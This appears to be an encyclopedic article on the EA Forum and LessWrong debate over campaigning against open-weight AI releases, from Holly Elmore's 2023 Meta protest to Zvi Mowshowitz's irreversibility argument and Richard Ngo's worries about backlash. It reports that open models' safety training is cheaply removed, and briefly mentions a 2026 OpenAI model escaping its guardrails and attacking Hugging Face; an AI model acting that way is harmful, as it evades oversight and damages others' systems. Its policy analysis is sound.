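# The EA Forum and LessWrong debate over opposing open-weight AI releases

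## Open-weight releases and the 2023 protest at Meta

From 2023 to 2025, writers on two internet forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, debated whether people who fear an AI catastrophe should campaign against companies that publish the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. In an open-weight release, a developer puts them online for anyone to download. People with suitable hardware and some expertise can then run and modify the model.

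OpenAI and Google mostly keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an API. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), which reproduces a press notice from campaigners, explains that this lets a company serve a version trained to behave safely and filter both requests and answers. A company that publishes its weights can't filter a model running on someone else's machine, and others can remove the safety training by training the model further. The company also can't withdraw the model if a danger comes to light later, because others already have copies. Forum writers call this irreversibility.

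Companies often call such releases "open source", as the forum writers usually did, but the name is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which is behind the best-known definition, also considers training data and code, which developers usually withhold. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama, Meta's family of language models, does not meet that definition. When Llama 2 came out, Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that the licence also restricted use, shutting out Meta's large competitors by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission.

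The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. LessWrong began as a site about clear reasoning, and much of it is now about AI. Their readers overlap and include safety researchers, grantmakers and employees of AI companies. Many worry about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and even more about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them.

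For those readers, the question was mostly strategic. A small movement has limited political capital, meaning goodwill, attention and influence, and every dispute uses some up. It could use some to oppose open-weight releases, or save it for disputes with the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

### Meta's releases, from Llama to Muse

Meta's releases were the first major occasion for the debate. The company made the original LLaMA models available to researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within weeks, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted the licence. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, followed in July 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025.

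Meta then turned away from open releases for a while. Its next model, Muse Spark, appeared almost exactly a year after Llama 4, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that Meta was hosting it without publishing the weights. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) described the accompanying essay, in which Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg warned against leaving superintelligence under the control of a few. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 three weeks after Muse Glimmer and would not say whether the weights would follow.

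On 15 October 2026 Meta did publish a large model, Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it has 816 billion parameters (weights), runs on two desktop Macs, and met the thresholds of Meta's own safety framework. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that it was the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though still behind Chinese ones. But Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

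Meta's policy is now to publish the weights of models a step behind its best, rather than the best it has, as it did in 2023. A protester from that year might count the change as a partial success, although Wang did not mention any campaign when explaining it, and the model Meta now gives away is far more capable than any the protesters objected to.

### The word "unsafe"

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training and a long-time effective altruist, worked at a think tank before taking up AI advocacy in April 2023. She said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that polls had changed her mind about what was possible. People in AI safety had long assumed that the public would not understand the issue, but the polls showed strong support for regulation.

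On 19 September, Elmore announced a demonstration outside Meta's San Francisco office for the 29th. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) called the company's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe", arguing that anyone with the weights can remove the safety measures. She asked Meta to stop releasing model weights before its models became more dangerous, to take AI risks seriously, and to take responsibility for harms its models caused.

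The highest-voted reply to Elmore's announcement was a criticism from Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. It scored 125 in readers' votes, and the announcement scored 114. Ngo wrote that protests are adversarial and prone to backlash, so an organiser has to be unusually careful about the message. He did not think Llama 2 was dangerous on anything close to the scale that worries AI safety people. He added that "current models are not dangerous yet" was already one of the main reasons people gave for ignoring the subject, so a slogan that was unclear on this point would strengthen their objection. He advised Elmore to protest the policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might do, rather than past releases.

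Elmore did not accept the distinction. She answered that the released models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later ones would be more unsafe because of what the models themselves could do. Ngo thought this made things worse because it used "unsafe" for two very different claims, which let a speaker advance the bold one and retreat to the modest one when challenged. He expected the Llama models released so far to do significantly more good than harm. He thought calling them unsafe would make the AI safety community "look like miscalibrated alarmists", and that in five or ten years it would be making proposals on existential risk with a history of false alarms.

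Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for animals, argued in the same thread that most people do not notice the difference between "this company's models are unsafe" and "this company's policy is unsafe". They conclude that the company's AI work is bad, which he thought was enough to put pressure on it. He argued that precision matters later, when campaigners meet legislators or the company. In his experience, protests with vague messages had helped to win quite detailed policies.

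A commenter called orthonormal objected that vagueness could lead to the wrong policy, one that protects people from moderate harms but does nothing about extinction, and saw the approach as hiding behind a milder cause. Johnston saw it as a partnership between groups that have different worries but can want the same regulation. He suggested that governments could treat frontier models like nuclear power plants, which nobody may switch on without meeting a long list of safety criteria. People worried about copyright and people worried about extinction could each add their own criteria, and the list itself would cause a useful delay.

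Another commenter, simeon_c, accepted Ngo's premise and argued that being well calibrated is better, all else being equal, but that here it competes with being heard. The commenter could think of no social movement that had been well calibrated. In simeon_c's view, climate campaigners had left large parts of the European public with exaggerated beliefs, which was bad but had probably helped their cause. Thus simeon_c would welcome an ordinary protest movement, as long as a moderate faction existed alongside it and serious debate continued in the background.

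The participants disagree mainly about whether claims made at protests affect how legislators later see the movement. Johnston agrees that precision matters when addressing legislators, and Ngo never claims that a crowd can follow a careful argument. Elmore asked Ngo how far he expected protests to define the AI safety community, but he did not answer in the thread. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, thought that climate protesters had not harmed climate scientists' reputation. These arguments rest only on analogy and personal experience. simeon_c asked whether anyone knew the research on radical flanks, the effect that a movement's more extreme wing has on its moderates, but nobody supplied any. Ngo's prediction is still open, since the five years he named run until 2028.

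### The complaint that Elmore withdrew

The announcement originally also demanded that Meta stop living off the goodwill of the open-source community when Llama was not open source. Ngo called this a grab-bag accusation and the opposite of the other complaints, since the protesters were asking for something much further from open source than what Meta was doing. Nearly everyone agreed with him, and even Johnston thought the demand pushed in the wrong direction.

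Elmore included the objection to Meta's use of "open source" because people trust the phrase from the history of open-source software, and she thought Meta was borrowing that trust for something different, under terms that arguably restrained competition. Ben West defended her, arguing that if Meta falsely claimed its models were curing cancer, critics could fairly object even if their own preferred policy would cure less cancer still. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, then asked what would happen if Meta gave in. In West's example, the company would start curing cancer, and onlookers would think it had responded sensibly. They would be baffled if a protester came back the next week to say that this was even worse. Meta could likewise satisfy the demand about Llama by releasing more.

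West was persuaded. Elmore called the point "maybe too subtle for a protest", and on 27 September, two days before the event, she wrote that she had removed it because it was too confusing.

The announcement also ran on LessWrong, where a reader pointed out a different error. The announcement referred to people removing Llama 2's safety measures, as did the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was criticising Llama at the time. But Meta had also published a base version with no safety training, so that version had no safety measures to remove. The press notice that insideHPC carried makes both points.

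### Whether Meta was the right target

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI progress, said he would attend the protest although he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". In a comment under Elmore's announcement, he gave reasons specific to open weights. Open-sourcing had served ordinary software well, but the ratio of benefit to harm looked different for AI, and he saw no sense in treating openness as always better. He agreed with Ngo that the existing Llama models were not dangerous. If Meta kept going, though, he thought its releases would eventually let terrorists do harm out of proportion to their numbers, and a single biological attack would probably cancel out all the good the releases had done. He also thought that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made mostly terrible arguments against worrying about AI safety.

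The commenter Gerald Monroe questioned the link to bioterrorism. He suggested that a model trained on text learns what people write down, while laboratory work also takes sight, touch and practice. Without data from real laboratories, he thought, the model might help a terrorist no more than a search engine would. Barnett's argument partly allows for this because it concerns later models. Still, much of the case against releases depended on a forecast of what those models would be able to do. Barnett's support suggests that Ngo's framing could win over people who would not support a general call to halt AI.

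Linch, a commenter who worked in grantmaking, also planned to attend. Linch had little prospect of a job at an AI company or in government AI policy, and so expected to lose less career capital by protesting than most people in a similar position would. Some of the money in effective altruism comes indirectly from Meta, and Linch also wanted to counteract any bias that this produced.

A commenter called Prometheus made the plainest objection to the choice of target. Prometheus argued that three of the four major AI companies were trying to build godlike AI as fast as they could while talking about safety, and that the fourth, Meta, dismissed safety but lagged behind. The commenter suspected that effective altruists disliked Meta because the other three had taken their talent and resources, and concluded that Meta did not yet deserve to be a target. Nobody in the thread replied.

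Part of that assessment has held up, since Chan still described Meta in August 2026 as struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claim that Meta was in no hurry looks outdated now that it has a division named Superintelligence Labs. Prometheus also judged Meta only by how fast it was moving. The objection that open-weight releases can't be undone is separate, and it applies even to a company in fourth place if its models are capable enough to do serious harm.

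Some LessWrong readers also questioned whether Meta's releases did net harm. One wrote that this was not clear while Meta trailed, since the releases gave safety researchers models to study, and another added that free models take income from the leading labs. Others replied, as Ngo had recommended, that they were worried about the policy continuing with stronger models. Another reader argued that protest works when nearly everyone agrees with you and few are paying attention, as when a man being stabbed in an alley shouts for help. This reader said that AI danger was still disputed and that giving a model away looks generous, so a protest against it might make the companies that kept theirs closed look good. Defenders cited polls in which the public favoured slowing AI down, but those polls were about AI in general, and one defender conceded that the public did not understand the risks of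 sharing weights.

### The day and its coverage

Elmore said in The Inside View that about 25 people came. DailyAI reported a banner reading "Don't open source doomsday" and quoted Elmore as saying, "Releasing weights is a dangerous policy". She added that the danger would grow as the models became more powerful, which is close to the message Ngo had asked for. The press notice mixed a warning about future capabilities with a statement from Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, about pornography, hateful content and graphic violence that people were already making with released models.

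Neither DailyAI nor the IEEE Spectrum extract on beSpacific mocked the protesters or misrepresented what they said, as Ngo had feared the press might. Both also reported the opposing argument that openness is how the public comes to trust the technology. Two reports in the technology press are not enough to show whether there was a backlash, and some forum writers later claimed that campaigns like this one strengthened organised opposition to AI safety.

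Elmore judged the event a success. She estimated that it cost around $2,000, excluding her salary, though a LessWrong commenter who included the value of participants' time estimated more than $10,000. She told The Inside View that press interest so exceeded her expectations that she could hardly handle it. She suspected that many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them a story. A second demonstration in October, aimed at the British government's AI summit, drew less attention, perhaps because it had no obvious opponent.

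She did not make open weights her main cause. Before the protest, she wrote on LessWrong that the message about irreversible proliferation was harder to get across than she had expected, even to knowledgeable people. She added that her next events would probably call for a pause in AI development, which would cover every kind of harm. When The Inside View interviewed her in early 2024, she was planning a protest at OpenAI.

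## The argument that a release cannot be undone

Zvi Mowshowitz is the most persistent advocate of the irreversibility argument, which Elmore had found hard to convey. He writes a long AI newsletter that also appears on LessWrong, and since 2023 he has repeatedly made the argument under much the same heading, "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This".

### Safeguards, competition and withdrawal

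In early October 2023, a new open-weight model from the French company Mistral prompted the argument. The researcher Paul Röttger had tried it for twenty minutes and was shocked at how readily it answered malicious requests. Several people replied that this made it more useful. Mowshowitz thought Mistral had done "the worst possible thing" by publishing the weights, but he credited the company with not pretending that the model was safe. He argued that publishing a model's weights in effect means publishing, within two days, a version that does what its user wants.

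He concluded that safety lasts only if a model never had the dangerous ability, and he applied this to loss of control as well as misuse. A lab can choose not to turn its model into an agent that acts on its own, but once the weights are public, somebody will do it on purpose.

Users with no bad intentions also have reasons to change a model. Mowshowitz expected open weights to create the strongest possible pressure to turn a model into whatever competes best. In 2024 he added that people and companies will feel pushed to give their AI systems more authority and take humans out of the loop, and that with open models nobody can hold this back without monitoring every computer.

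The last step in the argument is that a release cannot be undone, which concerned Mowshowitz because developers can make mistakes. A model may turn out to have unexpected abilities, its known abilities may have unexpected consequences, or society may later decide that the developer was careless. The developer therefore has to judge the risks correctly before releasing the model.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to shut it down, which OpenAI used after an incident in July 2026. One of its models escaped its guardrails and attacked Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish their weights. According to notes reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model. Nobody could have promised that about a model with copies on thousands of private machines,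 though being able to switch the model off did not prevent the attack. Two members of Congress then introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz supported the bill and noted that it left out open-weight models, which can't have a kill switch.

### The SecureBio preprint

The argument that a release cannot be undone does not show that any particular model is dangerous. In late October 2023, researchers at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, published a preprint that seemed to offer evidence about Llama 2. They had removed the model's safeguards at little cost, then given participants at an event an hour to try to get it to explain how to obtain a pandemic virus.

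Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of the researchers, liked much of the work but complained in *Public Weights?* (2023) that it was unclear which of two claims it was making. The first was that publishing weights is dangerous because other people can easily remove the safeguards, which he thought the preprint showed well. The second was that current models without safeguards already help someone to cause a pandemic. To test the second claim, the researchers would have needed a comparison group working without a language model. Kaufman guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%. Gerald Monroe had raised the same doubt in a comment on Elmore's announcement.

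Kaufman did not think the case for caution depended on Llama 2. He expected very good public models within a few years. He was unhappy with the implication, because he thought a world in which a few cautious organisations control all access would be a great loss. On the EA Forum, a commenter answered that current models saved experts time but did not replace them. The commenter doubted that anyone could persuade companies to withhold weights now, but thought it might be possible later, when the technology was good enough to be dangerous.

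The reply was that waiting may leave it too late to act. If a company discovers that its private model makes serious harm easier, it can restrict access while it learns more. If the model is public, according to the reply, "you're out of luck". A person can therefore accept that today's open models are harmless and still want companies to stop early, or at least to test thoroughly before each release. But the reasoning applies to any model whose abilities are uncertain, so it doesn't by itself settle how early a company should stop.

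### Safety research and the pace of AI

In autumn 2023, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, asked his followers to acknowledge that Yann LeCun, on the other side of the debate, was right about the research benefits of open models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model, and much of their work requires its weights. Critch listed recent work of this kind on open models including Llama 2, by well-known safety researchers such as Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks and Owain Evans. He wrote that without open models this work would not be happening, and only the largest companies would know what oversight techniques could reasonably achieve. He did not consider this argument decisive, or think that Meta's overall approach was safe.

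Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned about AI, agreed that the benefit was significant and that researchers could not fully replace it by other means. He still thought it was not worth the damage to timelines, meaning how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, "let alone the proliferation damage". Mowshowitz questioned how much of the work had needed Llama 2, since researchers might have used weaker models or asked a lab for access. In 2026 he still recommended such access, but warned against repeating the leak of the first LLaMA.

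In 2024 the LessWrong user D0TheMath challenged the claim that open-weight releases shorten AGI timelines. D0TheMath wrote in a short post that companies like Meta had not revealed any particularly interesting insight into architecture or training by publishing their weights, so it was hard to see how they had brought AGI closer.

Commenters suggested several ways in which a release could speed up AI development. Free models lead to more research and more profitable products, which attract investment, and outside developers improve the tools around a model. One commenter said that people working on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that was never the best of its kind, had produced a burst of new techniques. Another thought the worry made most sense for someone who believes that existing models are already close to AGI and mainly need better scaffolding, the software that lets a model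 use tools and carry out long tasks. Open weights let far more people experiment with scaffolding. One participant disagreed, arguing that the new techniques for combining language models had almost no value and that people would have developed the useful agent software through paid access anyway.

Nobody in the thread measured any of these effects, and the most detailed example involved image models rather than language models. But several participants who worried about future releases agreed with D0TheMath that the Llama models had made little difference to the pace. This weakens the part of Yudkowsky's reply about pace, at least for the releases he was discussing, but not the part about proliferation.

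Commenters in the thread were more favourable to Critch's point. One argued that publishing finished weights without the training methods helps safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers want to know how to train a better model, while safety researchers mostly want to check the properties of an existing one. Another added that safety research has more easy discoveries left because so few people work on it, and thought this probably outweighed the other drawbacks for now. The advantage may shrink as models grow, because fewer outsiders can afford to work on them. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, a LessWrong reader wondered whether as many as a hundred groups could usefully study it, and suspected that the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic would benefit most.

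Most of the worried commenters objected to a policy of publishing weights without any limit. One of them argued that once models are advanced enough, open weights make most protections against AI takeover impossible to apply consistently, since somebody will run the model without them. Nobody knows when models will reach that point. This commenter wanted every company releasing a model near the frontier to say clearly that it would stop publishing weights at some point, and what criteria it would use to decide when. General enthusiasm for open source would make stopping harder.

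A commenter also noticed that outsiders often believe AI safety people fear the direct effects of current releases, and ridicule them for it. The commenter blamed critics for spreading this idea but conceded that Mowshowitz's heading did not help. The heading is shorthand for a worry about the future, but a newcomer will naturally read it as a claim about the models people can download today. Ngo had objected to Elmore's use of "unsafe" for the same reason.

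### Llama 3.1 and a promise without a limit

Mowshowitz distinguished between the two claims when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), he wrote that he was "fine with this release". He considered the model more than 99% likely to be safe enough for all practical purposes and expected its direct effect to be positive, with only minor harms such as spam.

Mowshowitz based his confidence on what people already knew about models of that strength. He gave little weight to Meta's tests, which had found that the model offered insignificant help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. He argued that a fair test would give testers a version without safeguards and let them train it further and connect it to other software, because people will be able to do the same once the weights are released. He thought there was a very good chance that tests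 like Meta's would fail to detect the danger if a later model were dangerous.

Mowshowitz worried more about what the release might enable. He expected other developers, including America's rivals, to use the model mainly to train their own. He was also "dismayed" by Mark Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, which he read as a pledge to keep publishing weights until somebody stopped him. Mowshowitz objected to the lack of an upper limit rather than to open models as such, and he would have called the release good for the world if Zuckerberg had named a reasonable stopping point, even one much further along.

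In his essay, Zuckerberg also replied to the irreversibility argument. If China will steal the weights of closed models anyway, a company that keeps its weights private only delays their spread and gives up the benefits of openness. Mowshowitz agreed that the labs' security was woefully inadequate but thought they could improve it. He added that anyone who believed secrets were impossible to keep should want dangerous models stopped before anyone creates them. This is a fair answer, though it implies that the case for closed weights is only as good as the labs' security.

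Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer, as Linux is, because many people can inspect them. Mowshowitz replied that a Linux user's mistake mostly harms that user, who can fix it and try again, whereas a mistake with a very capable AI may harm everyone, and there may be no chance to try again.

Some users want open weights precisely because a release can't be undone. One LessWrong reader suggested that Meta could deliver most of the promised benefits with cheap access through an API, some research partnerships and a pledge never to delete people's customised models. Another answered that nobody could trust such a pledge, because Meta might go broke, change its chief executive or receive a legal demand to take something down. People who hold a copy of the weights don't have to trust Meta, because it can't take the model away from them, even if doing so would benefit the rest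 of the world.

A stated limit may not be enough, as a discussion shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 suggests. A LessWrong writer proposed that companies stop before models can copy themselves and survive without human help. A commenter objected that a test at release can't show what a model will be able to do later. In July 2024 nobody knew how to turn Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. By February 2025 anyone could do it very cheaply, with about a thousand training examples. The commenter expected something similar with Llama 4 once frontier models gained more dangerous abilities, and wanted limits based on the computing power used in training instead. The proposal's defender granted that such a limit might be workable, but asked how anyone could apply it to Llama 3, which was already out.

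A company that publishes its criteria for releasing models is better than one that has none, and Meta now has a safety framework with thresholds. But the criteria have to allow for improvements that other people will make to a model after the company has lost control of it, and it's hard to see how anyone can estimate those with much confidence.

### From Meta to Moonshot

By 2025 Mowshowitz was writing about Chinese companies as much as Meta. That June he wrote that DeepSeek had made itself look closer to the American labs than it was, partly by skipping precautions and irrevocably releasing its R1 model as soon as it was ready.

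In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Mowshowitz wrote *On Kimi K3* (2026) before the weights were out. He guessed that the model was about six months behind the best closed ones. He saw no sign of safeguards against misuse in biology, though he thought it would be foolish to rely on any that Moonshot had included. He put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He thought the most likely result was a modest increase in ordinary trouble. Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that an independent British test had found K3's hacking ability far behind that of frontier models, which fits Mowshowitz's mild forecast,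 at least on hacking.

The categories don't match those of 2024 exactly, but his estimate of the risk from a single release has clearly gone up. He also now has a specific threshold in mind, the level of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz placed Mythos in a class of its own because it could assemble all the parts of a cyberattack and carry them out by itself at scale. He expected an open model to reach that level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written a little later, he said this would probably happen within a year.

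Even so, he opposed a ban on Chinese open models that the White House was reportedly considering. He would think about keeping them out of critical infrastructure, but he called an earlier proposal to make American hosting companies liable for security breaches "deeply stupid", since it would send customers elsewhere and accomplish nothing. His opposition to a ban is consistent with the rest of his argument, because a national ban on using a model does not remove copies from anyone who means to do harm.

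By *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz had narrowed the heading over his discussion to open-weight frontier models. Under it he conceded that the level at which they become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected", and added that "the point stands". It does stand logically, because harmless models can't refute his claim that a sufficiently capable open model would be dangerous. Yet a reader in 2023 who took the heading as a guide to what would soon happen would have been misled. The argument is also of limited use to a company or legislator without an estimate of the threshold, and Mowshowitz's estimate has already been too low once, as his critics would have predicted.

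Scott Alexander, a writer widely read on both forums, argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the world might still be able to react after a dangerous release, because smaller misuse disasters would come first and push governments to act in time. Mowshowitz partly agrees, provided the danger does not arrive too suddenly, but he asks what governments could do once the weights are everywhere. He thinks they would have to monitor what everyone does with their computers, which would leave people less free than if the developer had never published the model.

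### Whether anything can fix it

There is no longer much dispute that nobody can recall a published model and that users can get around its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that rejects the choice between open and closed AI, accepts both points. The disagreement is over the claim that "nothing can fix this". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open models safer.

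The most promising technical idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. Mowshowitz allowed something close to this in 2023, when he wrote that the only meaningful safety was never to make the model capable. Moonshot tried a version of it in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights of its next model.

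In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported that carefully selecting training data makes a model considerably harder to tamper with, but that current techniques withstand only a limited amount of further training. Hacking ability may be especially hard to remove. A security tester whom Mowshowitz quoted in *On Kimi K3* said that finding weaknesses in software largely consists of reasoning about code, so a developer who removed a model's hacking ability would also make it worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for.

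Moonshot did not obviously suffer that disadvantage. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) noted that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used combined benchmark, but trailed badly on a test of scientific work and divided early users. Lambert had earlier argued that even open weights for Mythos would have been fine, but in the same October podcast, he and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models and cybersecurity.

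## The argument that opposing releases makes enemies

Ngo objected to how Elmore worded her protest, and worried more broadly that the campaign against open weights was turning potential allies into opponents. In one of the posts that Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter in October 2023, Ngo asked whether people facing a technical problem really wanted the hacker and open-source community against them.

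Mowshowitz agreed that insulting people has a downside and said he would rather not annoy programmers. But he believed that human survival depends on preventing sufficiently powerful open models, and the models' defenders seemed ready to fight for them on principle, so he did not see how anyone could avoid the conflict. Ngo replied in the comments on LessWrong.

### Ngo and Mowshowitz in October 2023

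Ngo gave two reasons, which he called weak, for thinking that opposing open releases was the wrong battle for the moment. First, he expected AI's takeoff from roughly human ability to far beyond it to be fast enough that open models would not matter much. Second, he expected clear cases of misuse before superintelligence arrived, and thought they would reduce people's enthusiasm for open source. He added that the fight had become unusually tribal.

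Mowshowitz asked whether Ngo thought humanity could survive a fairly fast takeoff with no long pause. If not, he argued, giving up the ability to slow down was a serious loss. He also asked when Ngo would restrict open models, if not now, and whether governments would wait until takeoff was well under way. Even if misuse did change minds, he thought campaigners had to prepare beforehand or they would miss the chance to act when a crisis came. He blamed the tribalism mostly on open-source advocates, who in his experience attacked their critics' motives and never admitted a downside.

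Ngo answered that any rule limiting how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train large models would also limit Meta and Mistral. Campaigners could therefore focus on whether a company was training a large model and mostly ignore what it did with the weights. He thought that singling out open source would mainly make them look as if they were "punching down" at small, scrappy communities on behalf of big technology companies. He suspected that some people liked the fight because it gave them obvious enemies, such as Yann LeCun.

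Mowshowitz agreed that such a rule would cover everyone but doubted that it would be strict enough, since he thought open models needed tighter limits than closed ones. Campaigners would have to defeat the whole industry to impose those limits on every company, and looser limits would leave open models dangerous. He thought it would be easier to restrict open models first, and expected that success to help with later restrictions. He did not expect open-source advocates to soften if campaigners stopped singling them out, since they opposed all restrictions.

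The two men's views on how fast AI will advance explain much of their disagreement. Suppose open models stay a year behind the best closed ones. If the leading labs go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few months, open models arrive too late to affect the outcome, and it makes sense to concentrate on the labs. But if governments hold the labs at one level for five years, open developers will reach that level after the first year, and the pause will fail unless it covers them too. Mowshowitz wanted to keep the option of a long slowdown, so he could not leave open models for later. Ngo's rule on training would close part of this gap if governments made it strict enough.

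They also disagreed about whether open-source advocates could change their minds. Mowshowitz expected them to treat every release that did not cause a catastrophe as further proof that they were right. He could not think of a prominent advocate who had said what evidence, short of an event that killed most people, would change their mind. Ngo thought they would change their minds as they took advanced AI more seriously and saw warning shots, which are limited harmful incidents that make a danger plain before a larger one occurs. He wrote that they were reasonable people holding on to a norm that had worked for almost every earlier technology, and that people unite behind their side when someone attacks it. He advised Mowshowitz to think of most people as about five times less open to abstract arguments than Mowshowitz was, and five times more responsive to social consensus.

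Ngo's forecast and Scott Alexander's later case for waiting both depend on a limited disaster happening first. Mowshowitz's forecast can hold without one, which is an advantage because nothing very bad happened for most of the next three years.

### The claim about e/acc

In July 2024, Ngo (2024) generalized his worry in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Examples include raising a lot of money and trying to stop others from releasing model weights. He argued that outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who would end up with more power, and they resist. The kinds of backlash he listed included an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI.

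One reader said they could see how the other kinds had come about, but not this one. Ngo replied that "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a loose movement that wants the fastest possible technological progress, had come together to defend open source, partly because AI safety people had attacked it. Since e/acc had links to Donald Trump's supporters, Ngo thought this might well lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. He called it "a massive own goal for AI safety".

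A commenter called Akash thought this exaggerated the role of open source. Akash argued that people in e/acc support open source because they want technology to advance as quickly as possible, so they would have clashed with anyone who proposed to slow AI down. Ngo answered that a disagreement can exist without becoming a political fight, and that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with the Democrats for a decade before it organised against them. He argued that e/acc had similarly been a group of anonymous Twitter accounts. In his view, hostility to open source from AI safety people was perhaps the biggest single reason that it became an organised force, because a movement is much easier to build when it has an enemy.

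He gave two examples. E/acc supporters had adapted a libertarian flag to dare governments to come and take their GPUs, the chips used for AI. He had also met serious libertarians who had moved towards e/acc because they too opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Neither example fits his claim very well, because the flag is about control of computing power and SB 1047 applied to large models whether or not their developers published the weights. Both policies are close to the general limits on training that Ngo had recommended in 2023 as the less provocative choice. The examples suggest that regulating AI makes enemies, but not that campaigning against open weights makes many more.

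Akash asked for further evidence that AI safety people had caused the change. Ngo replied, "No legible evidence jumps to mind," but promised to keep an eye out. He said such things are hard to pin down, and that he was relying on impressions from knowing people in both communities unusually well. Those impressions deserve some weight, but nobody else can check them.

Another commenter suspected that e/acc had sought lasting disagreements from the start, and that any position short of "open source will be fine forever" would have had much the same effect. The AI safety community couldn't have kept everyone quiet in any case. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had already compared releasing open models to giving everyone nuclear weapons. A later LessWrong review of Ngo's post argued that in America any politically prominent issue becomes polarised, unless the country changes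 how it votes. On that view, campaigners have to choose between attention and goodwill, however polite they are.

### Leaving some scenarios uncovered

Akash also asked what Ngo would have people do instead. Ngo suggested that they stop writing proposals to cover almost every possible danger. He thought it acceptable for a proposal to be useless in 20% of the scenarios that worry its author, or to leave 20% of the work to other people, because trying to cover the last fifth provokes far more resistance than covering the rest. He also thought that people who say they must "ensure" that AI goes well are bound to try to control others.

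Ngo thought open-weight models mostly belong in that last fifth. He wrote that if you think the most likely disaster starts in a big lab or a government, designing rules around open source is like putting out candles when your house is on fire. He expected governments, the public and even the labs to want regulation of the labs within a few years, unless someone made the idea toxic first. One of the best ways he could imagine to make it toxic was to turn it into a referendum on open source.

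Ngo allowed an exception for people who expect a disaster to come from competition among many AI systems, in which the most selfish ones spread, as Dan Hendrycks has argued. He thought they were mistaken about the danger but consistent in opposing open source. Another reader objected to his picture of open source as hacker collectives, pointing out that Meta was the largest supplier of open weights and that its latest Llama rivalled the best models available. If open developers are big companies near the frontier, ignoring them may leave out much more than a fifth of the problem.

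Ngo did have a plan for that case. His short *Twitter thread on open-source AI*, posted on 31 July 2024, began from a strong presumption in favour of open source, which had driven technical progress for decades and helped safety research. But he feared that attack would far outpace defence in the long run, because AI would help people invent new weapons while human bodies stayed as vulnerable as they are. He worried less about terrorists than about a state like North Korea becoming able to kill billions. He wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier to give the world time to prepare, and noted that they already did.

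If open models looked likely to catch up, Ngo favoured a compulsory "responsible disclosure" period. The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public. A developer would let people use the model, perhaps through an API, so that they could build it into their defences, and then publish the weights. Ngo got the idea from Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, but wanted the period to have a fixed length because he thought red tape and special interests could otherwise prolong it.

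This is a much smaller demand than a ban, and open-source developers might accept it more readily. It gives defenders a head start but doesn't make the release easier to undo. It would help most with weaknesses that people can repair in a few months, as they often can in software, and much less with a new pathogen. An American law also could not make a Chinese company wait.

### O'Keefe's defence

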